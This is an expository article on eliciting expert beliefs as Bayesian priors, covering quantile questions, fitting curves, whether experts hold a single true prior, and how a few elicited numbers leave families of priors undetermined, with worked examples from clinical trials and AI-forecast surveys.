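# Eliciting an expert's beliefs as a family of plausible priors, and checking whether the answers are informative enough

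## What is asked of an expert, and how does it become a prior?

Prior elicitation turns what an expert knows about an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution that a statistical analysis can start from. Statisticians have worked on it since the 1960s, and researchers use it in medicine, environmental science, management, physics and other fields. An expert can answer perhaps a dozen questions in an afternoon, but a probability distribution has infinitely many features, so many different distributions will agree with the answers. Most analysts choose one of them. Some statisticians prefer to keep the whole set, a family of plausible priors, and ask whether the expert's answers have made it small enough to be useful.

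### A prior and what the data do to it

Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, or prior: a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the data at hand come into play. A statistical model then supplies the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior distribution, or posterior, which is the prior after updating on the data. With θ for the unknown and y for the data, it reads

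p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

Here p(θ) is the prior and p(y | θ) is the likelihood. The denominator only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a paper on software for clinical trials, considers the share of patients who respond to a treatment. A convenient prior for a share is the beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Statisticians call these hyperparameters to distinguish them from the unknown quantity itself. If an expert's belief about the share has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10, matching those values gives α = 7.61 and β = 14.14. The resulting prior puts 95% of the probability between 0.17 and 0.56.

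Now 18 of 40 patients respond. With a beta prior and yes-or-no outcomes, Bayes' rule adds the number of responders to α and the number of non-responders to β. The posterior is a beta distribution with α = 25.61 and β = 36.14, which has a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The mean is between the expert's 0.35 and the 0.45 in the data, but somewhat nearer the data, because the trial has 40 patients and the prior weighs as much as about 22 (the sum of its α and β).

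The prior's influence depends largely on the amount of data. Penn also imagines a cautious expert whose prior has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and an optimistic one whose prior has a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.10. After 18 responses in 40 patients, their posterior means are 0.38 and 0.44, so nearly half of the original gap remains. After 180 responses in 400 patients, the gap would be less than one percentage point.

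Some problems never produce much data. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, reviewed 41 publications on clinical trials and point out that in rare diseases, where trials are small, the elicited information can be crucial to the conclusion. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, give a more extreme example, in which a company wants to know the probability that its new security system will fail. The first informative observation would be a breach, after which the company would probably change the system anyway.

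Complex models can have the same problem even when data are plentiful, because the data are spread over many parameters and may provide little information about some of them. But O'Hagan (2019) argues in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that when the data are strong, only a few parameters, and perhaps none, need rigorous elicitation. According to Penn, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance in 2026 calling on trial sponsors to show that their conclusions hold up when the prior changes.

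### Who does what

The expert knows the subject, the facilitator draws out that knowledge, and the analyst turns it into a prior. One person is often both facilitator and analyst, so people commonly speak of just an expert and an analyst. A scientist who wants to put numbers on their own opinion fills all three roles.

Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan divided the work into four stages in 2005, and later authors have largely kept the division:

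1. Setup: the analyst defines the problem, finds an expert and chooses the target quantities, meaning the things the expert will answer questions about.
2. Elicitation: the analyst puts the questions. The expert's answers are the elicited statistics, for example the median of a target quantity.
3. Fitting: the analyst looks for a prior that agrees with the elicited statistics.
4. Evaluation: expert and analyst look at the fitted prior together and decide whether it will do. If it won't, they go back to an earlier stage.

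Preparing for an elicitation can take more effort than asking the questions. In July 2014 O'Hagan ran a workshop for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health. The client wanted to know how many long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. Five experts spent the morning training, doing a practice run and going through a dossier of evidence, and the elicitation began at a quarter past two. The target quantity had also changed. Decent figures already existed for the rate of such conditions in 2012 and for the future population, so the experts had to judge only the percentage change in the rate.

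### Questions about parameters and questions about outcomes

During setup the analyst also decides whether to ask about the model's parameters (structural elicitation) or about observable outcomes (predictive elicitation). The choice matters little for a response rate, since a share of patients is easy to picture. It matters much more in a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, where a parameter might be the change in the log-odds of recovery per extra milligram of a drug. Few doctors have an opinion about that number, but they may well have one about how many of twenty patients on a given dose will recover.

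Kadane and colleagues wrote in 1980 that "even experienced observers have trouble answering questions on their beliefs about" parameters. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which quotes the remark, gives Bayesian neural networks as the extreme case, with thousands of parameters that have no interpretation. Questions about outcomes avoid this problem. For instance, *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues, 2020) divides all possible outcomes into non-overlapping categories and asks the expert for the probability of each.

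An answer about outcomes still has to reach the parameters somehow. The bridge is the prior predictive distribution, which is what the model and the prior together predict for observable outcomes before anyone has seen data:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

The integral averages the model's predictions over every value of θ, weighted by the prior. The same expression is the denominator in Bayes' rule, except that y here ranges over every possible outcome instead of being fixed at the observed data.

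For many models nobody can solve the integral on paper. Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024), in *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows*, describe the usual substitute, a two-step simulation. The computer draws a value of θ from the prior, then draws an outcome from the model using that value. After many repetitions, the outcomes approximate p(y). The analyst can compare them with what the expert expects and adjust the prior until they match.

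With the beta prior from the example, the first step might yield a response rate of 0.29 and the second 11 responders among 40 simulated patients. Over many repetitions, the number of responders averages 14, with a standard deviation of about 5. Even if the expert knew the rate was exactly 0.35, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3. An expert's range for the number of responders therefore reflects both uncertainty about the rate and chance variation among the 40 patients, and the two are hard to separate. Mikkola and colleagues mention a remedy that Kadane and Winkler proposed in 1988, which is to ask first about only the average outcome and then ask separately about the scatter around it.

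Bockting and Bürkner (2025) observe in *elicito*, a paper on a software package for elicitation, that experts understand questions about outcomes, but the answers often constrain the hyperparameters only weakly. They add that questions about parameters can constrain the hyperparameters well but often mean little to the expert. This depends on the expert's field, since economists, as Kadane and Wolfson (1998) remarked, habitually think in parameters.

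### Three quantiles and a convenient curve

For any target quantity, the analyst has to choose which summary to ask the expert for, and quantiles have become the default. A quantile is a value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The median is the 50% quantile, and the lower and upper quartiles are the 25% and 75% quantiles.

People estimate means less well than medians because their estimates of the mean of a lopsided distribution drift towards its median. They are even worse at estimating variances. Garthwaite and colleagues concluded that people neither interpret the term "variance" well nor attach sensible numbers to it. Experts can give a median without understanding that concept. For a new drug that might cause blood clots, Falconer and colleagues suggest asking for the value that a patient's probability of a clot is equally likely to fall below or above. The expert then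 finds the quartiles by splitting each half into two equally likely parts.

The analyst could instead name some values and ask how probable it is that the quantity exceeds each one. But people tend to anchor on a named value. O'Hagan asked people on training courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 8 million. The order of the questions was random, with about 90 people getting each order. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. Mikkola and colleagues cite an experiment with 103 judges in which asking for quantiles worked slightly better than asking for probabilities.

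Some quantiles are easier to judge than others. Another of O'Hagan's exercises concerned a taxi ride to Heathrow that normally takes 33 minutes. Some participants first gave a time they were 95% sure not to exceed, while others first gave a time they were "almost sure" not to exceed. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. This was one small sample, but the result suggests that people interpret "95%" as "very likely", which is a reason to prefer quartiles to the ends of a 95% interval.

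The case for asking for quantiles is open to doubt. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (Pitcan, 2026) cites an experiment by Goldstein and Rothschild in which people who built a whole distribution on a screen did better than people who stated its summaries directly. O'Hagan worries that experts in such exercises start arranging their counters into a pleasing shape.

Once the analyst has a median and two quartiles, fitting is quick. The analyst picks a standard distribution and chooses the hyperparameters that minimize the squared mismatch with the expert's answers. According to Pitcan, practitioners have largely settled on this method. The expert sees the resulting curve and may revise the answers. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which O'Hagan used in the 2014 workshop, includes software for this step. More than half of the publications that Morgan and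 colleagues reviewed used some variant of it.

In an example from Penn, an expert puts the 25% quantile of a response rate at 0.20, the 60% quantile at 0.35 and the 80% quantile at 0.50. A beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 4 comes close, placing 26%, 57% and 81% of the probability below those three values. The fit is inexact because two hyperparameters cannot in general match three answers. Mikkola and colleagues consider such extra answers an advantage, since an expert's numbers are rough and a compromise between them may represent the expert's beliefs better than an exact match to two.

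The analyst then uses the fitted curve as the expert's belief. This step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the expert stated only three numbers and the analyst chose the beta shape. Analysts often choose a shape because it makes the computation easy.

The 2014 workshop at least made the choice of distribution explicit. The group had agreed on three probabilities for the change in the rate of long-term conditions. O'Hagan first fitted a Student-t distribution, a symmetric bell shape with heavy tails, but rejected it because the group's judgments were lopsided. A lognormal distribution starting at −2% fitted better, but it made any fall of more than 2% impossible, which none of the three agreed probabilities implied. O'Hagan pointed this out, and the experts accepted it.

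Showing the expert the fitted curve helps catch a bad one, but it doesn't address the other curves that would have fitted the answers equally well. Bockting and Bürkner state that elicited statistics typically fail to single out one set of hyperparameters, so several priors are equally consistent with what the expert said. A close fit therefore shows only that a prior is compatible with the answers, and cannot show that it is the expert's own. Winkler denied as early as 1967 that an expert has a true prior waiting to be found.

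### Two meanings of "informative"

The literature uses "informative" to describe both priors and the answers used to build them. An informative prior expresses definite knowledge about the unknown quantity, so in practice it tends to be narrow. Elicited statistics are informative enough when they shrink the family of plausible priors enough for the purpose at hand, even if the priors that remain are wide.

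Suppose an expert has no idea what the response rate is and gives 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 as the lower quartile, median and upper quartile. The only beta distribution with these quartiles is the flat one, with α = β = 1. If the analyst requires a beta distribution, the answers therefore determine the prior completely, even though it is vague.

Suppose the expert gives only a median of 0.35. Beta distributions of almost any width can have that median, and a fitting program may well settle on a very narrow one. Bockting and Bürkner warn that when the variance of the prior collapses towards zero during fitting, the expert's answers probably gave the program too little information. The narrow prior is therefore not a sign that the expert was confident.

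## Does an expert have a single true prior to be found?

Winkler argued in *The Assessment of Prior Distributions in Bayesian Analysis* (1967) that an expert has knowledge about a quantity but no ready-made distribution for it, and that the questioning helps the expert build one. The result is a "satisficing" prior, to use Herbert Simon's word for a solution that is good enough. The expert accepts it for the moment and might accept a somewhat different one next week.

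Many Bayesians hold that a rational person's belief is a definite probability distribution, however hard it may be to extract. Whether they are right affects what an analyst should do when several priors fit the expert's answers. Asking more questions helps in some cases, but in others it mostly produces precision that the expert never had.

### One person, several priors

Winkler had people assess their priors in more than one way. Schick and Lin (1976), in *Decision Making with the Aid of a Subjective Prior Distribution*, list the four techniques in his questionnaire. For the response rate in a drug trial, they would look roughly like this:

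- Cumulative distribution: the person states quantiles, such as the median and quartiles.
- Density: the person describes the curve itself, starting with the most likely rate.
- Equivalent prior sample: the person says how many patients' worth of data their knowledge amounts to, and how many of those patients responded.
- Hypothetical future sample: the person imagines new data, say 12 responses among 20 patients, and says what they would believe after seeing them.

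Someone who had a fixed prior, reported it exactly and followed Bayes' rule would give the same distribution all four times. Winkler saw no reason to expect this, because the method of questioning can change how a person looks at the problem.

The gap can be large when a prior is inferred from how an expert responds to imagined data. In Penn's example, the expert's prior for the response rate has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10, which gives it the same weight as about 22 patients. After 12 responses in 20 patients, Bayes' rule would move the mean to 0.47. Suppose the expert says 0.40 instead. A beta prior with a mean of 0.35 moves that little only if it has the weight of 80 patients, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.05. The expert therefore has two priors, one twice as wide as the other. This case is invented, but Ward Edwards and other psychologists found in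 the 1960s that people often revise their probabilities less than Bayes' rule requires, so priors built from imagined data will tend to be too narrow.

Staël von Holstein compared two of these techniques in *Two techniques for assessment of subjective probability distributions* (1971). Subjects assessed the long-run frequencies of random devices such as irregular dice, both by giving a median and quartiles and by judging the impact of four hypothetical samples. The two sets of distributions differed substantially, but the differences shrank as the experiment went on. This result fits both sides' views. Winkler's opponents could say that practice removed errors and brought out what the subjects had believed all along, and Winkler could answer that the subjects learned to make their answers agree.

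*Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments* (2024), which concerns clinical trials, calls the agreement between prior and posterior judgments a "litmus test" for whether an elicited prior reflects the expert's "true prior beliefs". By this test, if the expert rejects the posterior that follows from the prior and some data, the prior was wrong. This assumes that the expert's reaction to data is more trustworthy than their direct statements about the quantity. In the example above, the answer of 0.40 could mean that the expert's belief was narrower than stated, or that the expert is bad at updating.

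Schick and Lin's own paper includes a small example of a prior being constructed. They wrote a computer program that prompts the user for quantiles and checks the answers for consistency. In their demonstration, a manager estimating how many customers will request a service gives a median of 280 and quartiles of 270 and 300. The program then prompts the manager to say whether the true number is as likely to fall between 270 and 300 as outside that range, as it must be if those are the quartiles. The manager disagrees, goes back over the answers, lowers the bottom quartile to 265 and is then content. The exchange doesn't show whether 265 was the manager's real lower quartile from the start. The program stops when the answers are consistent and the manager is satisfied, which is more or less what Winkler meant by satisficing.

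### Three reasons for keeping a family

Suppose an expert gives a median of 0.35 for a response rate, with quartiles of 0.28 and 0.42. Should the analyst also keep a prior whose median is 0.33?

If the expert has one definite distribution in mind and has reported its median and quartiles exactly, the family consists of all priors with those values. It is still large because three numbers leave the tails and most of the shape open, a situation we can call incomplete questioning. The answers give no reason to favour one member over another, since all of them match perfectly. Repeating a question doesn't narrow the family, but a new one, for example about the 95% quantile, removes every prior that disagrees with the new answer. Enough new questions would make the family as small as desired.

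If the expert has a definite distribution but reports it with some error, a median of 0.33 is quite possible, though a little less likely than 0.35. The family then consists of priors close to the stated answers, but it may not include one that matches them all, since the answers may contradict each other. Priors that imply larger errors deserve less weight. Clearer questions, practice, and asking for the same quantity in several ways reduce the error and so narrow the family.

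More questions do help with reporting error, but only up to a point. If n answers have errors with the same standard deviation s, and any two errors have correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of

s² (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

This falls towards zero as n grows if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but it never falls below half of s² if their correlation is 0.5. The formula also assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If a misleading question pushes every answer upwards, repeating it won't remove the bias.

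The remaining possibility is that the expert has no definite median. The expert would be equally happy with 0.33 or 0.35, and would reject 0.20. This is indeterminate belief, and the family consists of all the priors that the expert, after reflection, is not prepared to rule out. More questions can show where the family's boundaries lie but cannot shrink it. An expert who is asked more questions anyway will probably answer them out of politeness, and the analyst will end up with a narrower family than the expert's beliefs justify. Only new evidence about the drug, or further thought about existing evidence, gives the expert grounds for narrowing the family. Until then, the analyst has to use the whole family in the analysis.

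Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended sets of probabilities from the 1970s on, made much the same distinction in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985). Levi called an incomplete measurement of a definite belief "imprecision" and a belief that is itself unsettled "indeterminacy". Psychologists separate the two as well. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* distinguishes vagueness in the uncertainty from vagueness in how someone expresses it. A forecaster who says there is "a good chance" that the noon temperature will exceed 75° expresses a vague uncertainty about a precise event.

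Much of the recent statistical work on families of priors deals only with incomplete questioning. Bockting and colleagues observe that when the expert's answers concern only observable outcomes, the concept of a true prior doesn't apply to their fitting method, and repeated runs can find different priors. Their suggestions for narrowing the result include choosing more informative target quantities and asking for more quantiles. This is good advice if the expert has further precise opinions to give, but it doesn't correct errors in the original answers, since every run is fitted to them.

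In practice, incomplete questioning, reporting error and indeterminate belief usually occur together. An analyst can partly tell them apart by asking for the same quantity again in different words. The answers should be identical if the questioning was merely incomplete, but should vary if the expert reports beliefs with error. An expert with an indeterminate belief may also give varying answers, but should be unmoved when shown the discrepancy and see no reason to prefer either answer. This test is rough, because someone with a definite belief but poor access to it could react the same way.

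### The case for a definite belief

The strongest support for a single prior comes from betting. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who did most to found the subjective view of probability, defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would be willing either to buy or to sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Prices that obey the laws of probability are called coherent, and any others expose the person to a sure loss.

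*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) reports one author's probabilities for how another would die: 0.33 for heart failure, 0.27 for cancer, 0.23 for any other disease and 0.12 for anything other than natural causes. These cover every possibility but add up to only 0.95. Someone who sold a ticket paying $1 on each cause at those prices would collect 95 cents and pay out $1, whatever the cause of death.

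De Finetti's argument shows that a person who has definite prices should make them coherent, but not that people have definite prices. His definition just assumes it, by requiring one number for both buying and selling. Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derived probabilities from preferences, needed a similar premise, that a person can rank any two courses of action. That premise and a few other axioms imply a unique probability distribution. Savage acknowledged that real people fit the theory only loosely. In a passage that Lindley and colleagues quote, he noted that we feel "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and complained that neither his theory nor any other device he knew made this distinction less vague.

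Lindley and two colleagues treat the expert as a measuring instrument. A surveyor's angles and distances never quite satisfy the laws of geometry, because each contains some error. The surveyor still assumes that the field has a definite shape, and looks for the one that best explains the measurements. Similarly, Lindley and his colleagues assume that a person has, "in some sense", a coherent set of probabilities π but states a distorted version q, and they try to estimate π from q.

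Their example is the probability of a major energy crisis in the United States within a decade. Suppose someone puts it directly at 0.7. The same person also puts it at 0.5 if some other event occurs and at 0.8 if it doesn't, and the other event has a known probability of one half. The indirect route gives

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65

If all three judgments have independent errors of the same size, the indirect figure has half the error variance of the direct one, because it averages two judgments. It therefore gets twice the weight:

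(0.70 + 2 × 0.65) / 3 ≈ 0.67

The combined estimate is three times as precise as the direct answer alone, where precision means one divided by the variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is still 0.67 but is only 1.5 times as precise as the direct answer. Repeated answers from one person are rarely independent because, as Lindley and colleagues say, the person is likely to remember earlier thoughts and answers. An analyst who assumes independence can therefore get a sensible central estimate but be much too confident in it.

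In one of their examples, the model allows for enough error that a person whose true probability is 0.5 might report anything from 0.27 to 0.73. They assumed this range for the sake of the arithmetic, but it gives an idea of how wide a family of priors could be even for an expert with a definite belief.

The obvious objection is that nobody can observe the true π to check the estimate against it, whereas another surveyor could re-measure the field. Lindley and colleagues themselves also ask why the judgments someone must supply about the size of the expert's errors should be coherent when the expert's answers are not. They reply that the regress of judgments about judgments has to stop somewhere, and that a fallible person can often correct their own inconsistencies by reflecting with pencil and paper. This seems reasonable as a description of people, but it partly supports Winkler's point,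 because the person may form a new belief by reflecting rather than recover an existing one.

The paper's external approach avoids the issue by having a decision maker treat the expert's answer as data about the world. A patient who hears a doctor put the chance of appendicitis at 0.67 can ask how often doctors give such answers when the appendix is inflamed and when it isn't, without taking a view on what the doctor truly believes. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a stated 0.67 should lead the decision maker to a probability of 0.75, while the best estimate of what the expert really believes is 0.66. Only the second figure requires the expert to have a true prior.

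O'Hagan and Oakley defended the measurement view in *Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly* (2004). They accept that elicited numbers are rough, but they see this as a practical fault in elicitation, not a reason to replace probability with another way of representing uncertainty. The analyst can describe the roughness with probabilities too, and they built a statistical model that does so for a whole prior. The model produces a weighted family of priors. This works well when an expert has a true prior and reports it with error, but less well when the expert's belief is indeterminate, because the weights then describe errors around a true prior that doesn't exist.

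The philosopher Adam Elga went further in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), arguing that it is irrational to have indeterminate beliefs at all. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how probable it is that the next object will also be toothpaste. On his view, a rational person must have an exact probability for this, even if the evidence seems to support only a range, say from 0.1 to 0.8.

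Elga then considers two bets on the same proposition, offered one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the proposition is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. For a person with a definite probability p, bet A has a positive expected value when p is below 0.6, and bet B when p is above 0.4, so that person always wants at least one of the bets. With the range from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet has a negative expected value for some probability in the range. A natural rule allows the person to decline any such bet, so they may decline both and miss out on a certain $5.

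Defenders of ranges can respond by changing the rule, for example by requiring people to judge the two bets as a package. Elga answers that someone who has already declined bet A would then have to accept bet B, while someone who had never heard of bet A could refuse it, although bet B offers both people the same prospects. This is a strong argument against acting on a range, but a much weaker one against a statistician who keeps a family of priors because the expert's answers were noisy or incomplete, since that family describes what the statistician knows about the expert.

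### The case for ranges

A single prior can express how much someone knows, though a single probability cannot. One person may give a probability of one half to the next patient responding because a hundred earlier patients split evenly, and another because they know nothing about the drug. A beta distribution with α = β = 50 can represent the first person's beliefs, and a flat one the second's. Both priors give one half, but after nine responses in ten patients, the first gives 0.54 for the next patient and the second gives 0.83. The case for using a range of priors therefore has to be that some people can't honestly choose even the width of a single prior.

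Peter Walley made that case in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). He kept de Finetti's tickets but dropped the requirement that people buy and sell at the same price. A person's lower probability is the most they would pay for a $1 ticket, and their upper probability is the least they would accept for selling one. At prices between the two, they decline to trade. For example, someone might pay up to 25 cents for a ticket on the next patient responding and sell one for no less than 45 cents. These prices don't expose them to a certain loss, and they correspond to the family of all probabilities from 0.25 to 0.45.

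On this account, the answers for the four causes of death, 0.33, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.12, are coherent if they are read only as buying prices, because a person who buys all four tickets spends 95 cents and is sure to get a dollar back. If the other three causes have at least 0.62 between them, heart failure can have at most 0.38, so its probability lies between 0.33 and 0.38. Lindley and colleagues come close to this reading when they mention an alternative to their own procedure. If someone gives 0.62 to an event and 0.34 to its opposite, an analyst could accept any probability for the event between 0.62 and 0.66. One theory therefore treats the two answers as an error to correct, while the other accepts them as a range. To know which reading is right, the analyst would have to ask whether the person is also willing to sell at those prices, and elicitation sessions rarely include that question.

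Critics reply that an expert who can't say whether a probability is 0.33 or 0.35 can hardly say that its lower bound is exactly 0.25. A range replaces one exact number with two, and putting ranges around the bounds only adds more. Walley answers that the bounds need not describe the expert's beliefs exactly. An expert who says she would pay 25 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens commits herself to that price, but she may well be willing to pay 27 cents. Her lower bound of 0.25 is therefore safe, even if it isn't the highest she would accept.

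This answer works, but it makes the range harder to interpret. If the bounds may be looser than the expert's belief, part of the range reflects indeterminate belief and part reflects what the expert hasn't yet said. An analyst who sees a range from 0.25 to 0.45 can't tell how much of it more questions would remove.

### Do people have the answer before the question?

Neither side can settle this with arguments about rationality alone, because the question is partly about how people actually arrive at their numbers. In *Where do Bayesian priors come from?* (2007), Patrick Suppes complained that how priors form had received little attention, and he found it especially hard to excuse neglecting the role of past experience. There is more evidence on whether experts' answers are stable than on how priors form.

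Some evidence favours the view that an expert has a definite belief. In a test of a method meant for clinical trials, 12 participants placed adhesive dots, each worth 5% probability, in bins along a line to show their beliefs about the effect of warfarin, a blood thinner, on three-year survival. When they repeated the exercise, their answers agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is impressive, but the sample is tiny and people can remember where they put their dots. The technique was also the same both times, so any distortion it introduced would have recurred.

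Comparing techniques is a harder test. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* (1996) compared a scale from 0 to 100 with two seven-point rating scales in two sets of data. The answers correlated highly, and the rating scales were just as reliable as the probability scale. People apparently have some stable sense of how likely things are, but they may not have stable numbers, because two scales can correlate perfectly even if one always gives answers ten points higher. *Encoding Subjective Probabilities* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1983) reviewed the earlier experiments using the standard tools of psychological measurement, such as reliability and internal consistency, yet ended by relating the results to a view of subjective probabilities as vague.

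Surveys of AI researchers provide the most striking evidence on the other side. Falconer and colleagues note that a facilitator can ask for quantiles or for the probabilities of fixed values. If an expert has a definite distribution, both sets of answers come from the same curve. Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues tried both in a 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents, chosen at random, gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the probability that it would happen within fixed numbers of years.

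The researchers who were given fixed years made later forecasts. In a 2017 summary for the research group AI Impacts, Grace reported that researchers asked for the 50% point gave a median answer of 40 years, while those given fixed years gave a median probability of only 30% for 40 years ahead. If the researchers had definite beliefs and reported them exactly, that probability should have been about 50%. Half of those asked for the 50% point put it at 40 years or sooner, and anyone who does so has to give at least 50% for year 40. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the gap came from a difference of opinion between the two groups.

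Another change of wording had an even larger effect. Averaged over both ways of asking, the 2016 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 45 years. Other respondents, asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, gave a 50% chance of that within 122 years. The two events aren't quite identical, but it is hard to see how machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people and still leave an occupation that no one could automate for another 77 years.

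The gap also appeared in a much larger survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues reported the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in late 2023. The 50% point was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, compared with 2060 and 2164 a year earlier. Both forecasts had moved a long way, and the gap between them had narrowed from 104 years to 69, but it was still very large. These dates are now mainly of historical interest as forecasts, but they are still good evidence about elicitation.

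Random reporting error can't explain this, since it would largely cancel out across hundreds of people. If the researchers did have definite beliefs, each wording must have biased their answers systematically, and we can't tell from the surveys which bias was smaller. On Winkler's simpler account, most of these researchers had no probability distribution over dates until someone asked for one, and they built it from whatever the question brought to mind. That seems the better explanation for a quick questionnaire about an unfamiliar quantity. It is less convincing for a doctor who has treated hundreds of similar patients and spends a day with a trained facilitator. The survey respondents had no practice round, and nobody showed them that their answers conflicted with those to a differently worded question.

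In a few minutes, an analyst with access to the expert can ask for the 50% point, ask later for the probability at a fixed value, and show the expert any conflict. Some experts will recognise one answer as a slip and withdraw it. If the expert stands by both, or can't choose between them, the analyst has good reason to keep priors that fit either answer. Asking for five more quantiles in the original wording won't change that.

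## How much do a few elicited numbers leave open?

Suppose an expert has a definite distribution in mind and reports it without error, so that there is a family of plausible priors only because the questions are incomplete. The priors in this family can still be surprisingly varied. A median and two quartiles leave the shape of the prior open, though one more quantile helps. When the questions are about observable outcomes, the answers may also fail to determine how much the expert knows about the parameter, a problem that more quantiles of the same outcome can't fix.

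### Three curves for the same quartiles

Suppose an expert gives a lower quartile of 1, a median of 1.7 and an upper quartile of 2.7 for a quantity that can't be negative. The gamma, lognormal and inverse gamma distributions, all standard for positive quantities, can each come close to these three answers. Each has two hyperparameters, a single peak and a long right tail. The gamma matches the answers to within about 0.01. The inverse gamma fits worst, with quartiles of 1.02 and 2.82 and a median of 1.63, but few experts would object to differences of that size.

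The three curves agree much less about what lies above the upper quartile:

| Fitted prior | Mean | 90% quantile | 95% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 2.010 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Lognormal | 2.189 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| Inverse gamma | 2.668 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 17.4 |

If the quantity were the cost of a repair in thousands of pounds, an insurer expecting 1,000 repairs would budget £2.0 million with the gamma prior and £2.7 million with the inverse gamma. The probability that a repair costs more than £10,000 is about 0.04% under the gamma and 2.9% under the inverse gamma, and the expert's answers don't favour either prior.

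The obvious next question is the 95% quantile, the cost that only one repair in twenty will exceed. An answer near 4.7 would favour the gamma, and one near 7.4 the inverse gamma. But people answer questions about tails badly. O'Hagan's taxi exercise suggested that they hear "95%" as "very likely", and Bockting (2026), in *Simulation-based expert prior elicitation*, advises against asking for the 1% and 99% quantiles because people reason poorly about very improbable events and tend to be overconfident. The 90% quantile is easier to judge, but the gamma and the lognormal differ there by only 0.4, which is probably less than the error in the expert's answer. The 95% quantile seems a reasonable compromise because it can rule out the inverse gamma or the gamma, though it may not separate either from the lognormal.

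The analyst can also ask the expert about what the curves imply. An expert who can't give a 95% quantile may still have a view on whether repairs above £10,000 happen once in 35 cases or once in 2,500.

### The analyst's share in the result

Most published analyses show one fitted curve and no alternatives. Stefan, Evans and Wagenmakers (2022), in *Practical Challenges and Methodological Flexibility in Prior Elicitation*, count the choice of curve among the "researcher degrees of freedom" in elicitation, meaning decisions that affect the result and that a researcher could defensibly have made differently. They find such decisions in the setup, the questioning and the combination of several experts' answers, and warn that different decisions can produce very different priors from the same experts.

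Their synopsis on the blog Bayesian Spectacles uses two methods of combining experts' curves to illustrate the problem. A linear pool takes a weighted average of the curves. A logarithmic pool raises each curve to a power that reflects its weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the product.

Suppose two experts have normal priors for a test score, with means of 40 and 60 and a standard deviation of 5 each. With equal weights, the linear pool has two peaks, a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 11. The logarithmic pool has a single peak at 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Its density is therefore highest at a score that both experts consider unlikely. Logarithmic pooling also assigns zero probability to any value that either expert gives zero probability.

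Stefan and colleagues worry that undocumented choices make informed Bayesian methods easy to criticise, since a researcher who wants a particular answer can pick the curve or pool that gives it. But these choices may matter little in ordinary hypothesis tests. Bayesian Spectacles also summarises a preprint on expert agreement, which found that switching between elicited priors in psychology rarely changed the direction of the Bayes factor (a measure of how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another) or its category of evidence. This is much less reassuring for the insurer, whose budget depends directly on the mean and the tail, than for a psychologist who wants to know which hypothesis the data favour.

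### A parameter hidden behind noise

The expert answered questions about repair costs, the same quantity the analyst needed a prior for. Answers leave more open when the expert describes outcomes and the analyst needs a prior for a parameter that governs them.

Suppose a school inspector has to predict the exam mark of a pupil at a school she has never visited. Let θ be the school's average mark and y the pupil's mark. The model is

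y | θ ~ Normal(θ, σ)

θ ~ Normal(50, τ)

where the second number in each bracket is a standard deviation. Pupils at the school vary around its average with standard deviation σ, and τ measures the inspector's uncertainty about that average. She gives 33.55, 50 and 66.45 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of y.

The pupil's mark is 50, plus the school's departure from 50, plus the pupil's departure from the school's average. Both departures are normal and independent, so their variances add:

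y ~ Normal(50, √(τ² + σ²))

The 95% quantile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The inspector put it 16.45 above, so √(τ² + σ²) = 10, and hence

τ² + σ² = 100

This equation is all her answers imply about τ and σ. The pairs that satisfy it form a quarter circle of radius 10, and every pair on the quarter circle reproduces her three quantiles exactly. A fitting program would report zero loss (no mismatch with her answers) for any of them.

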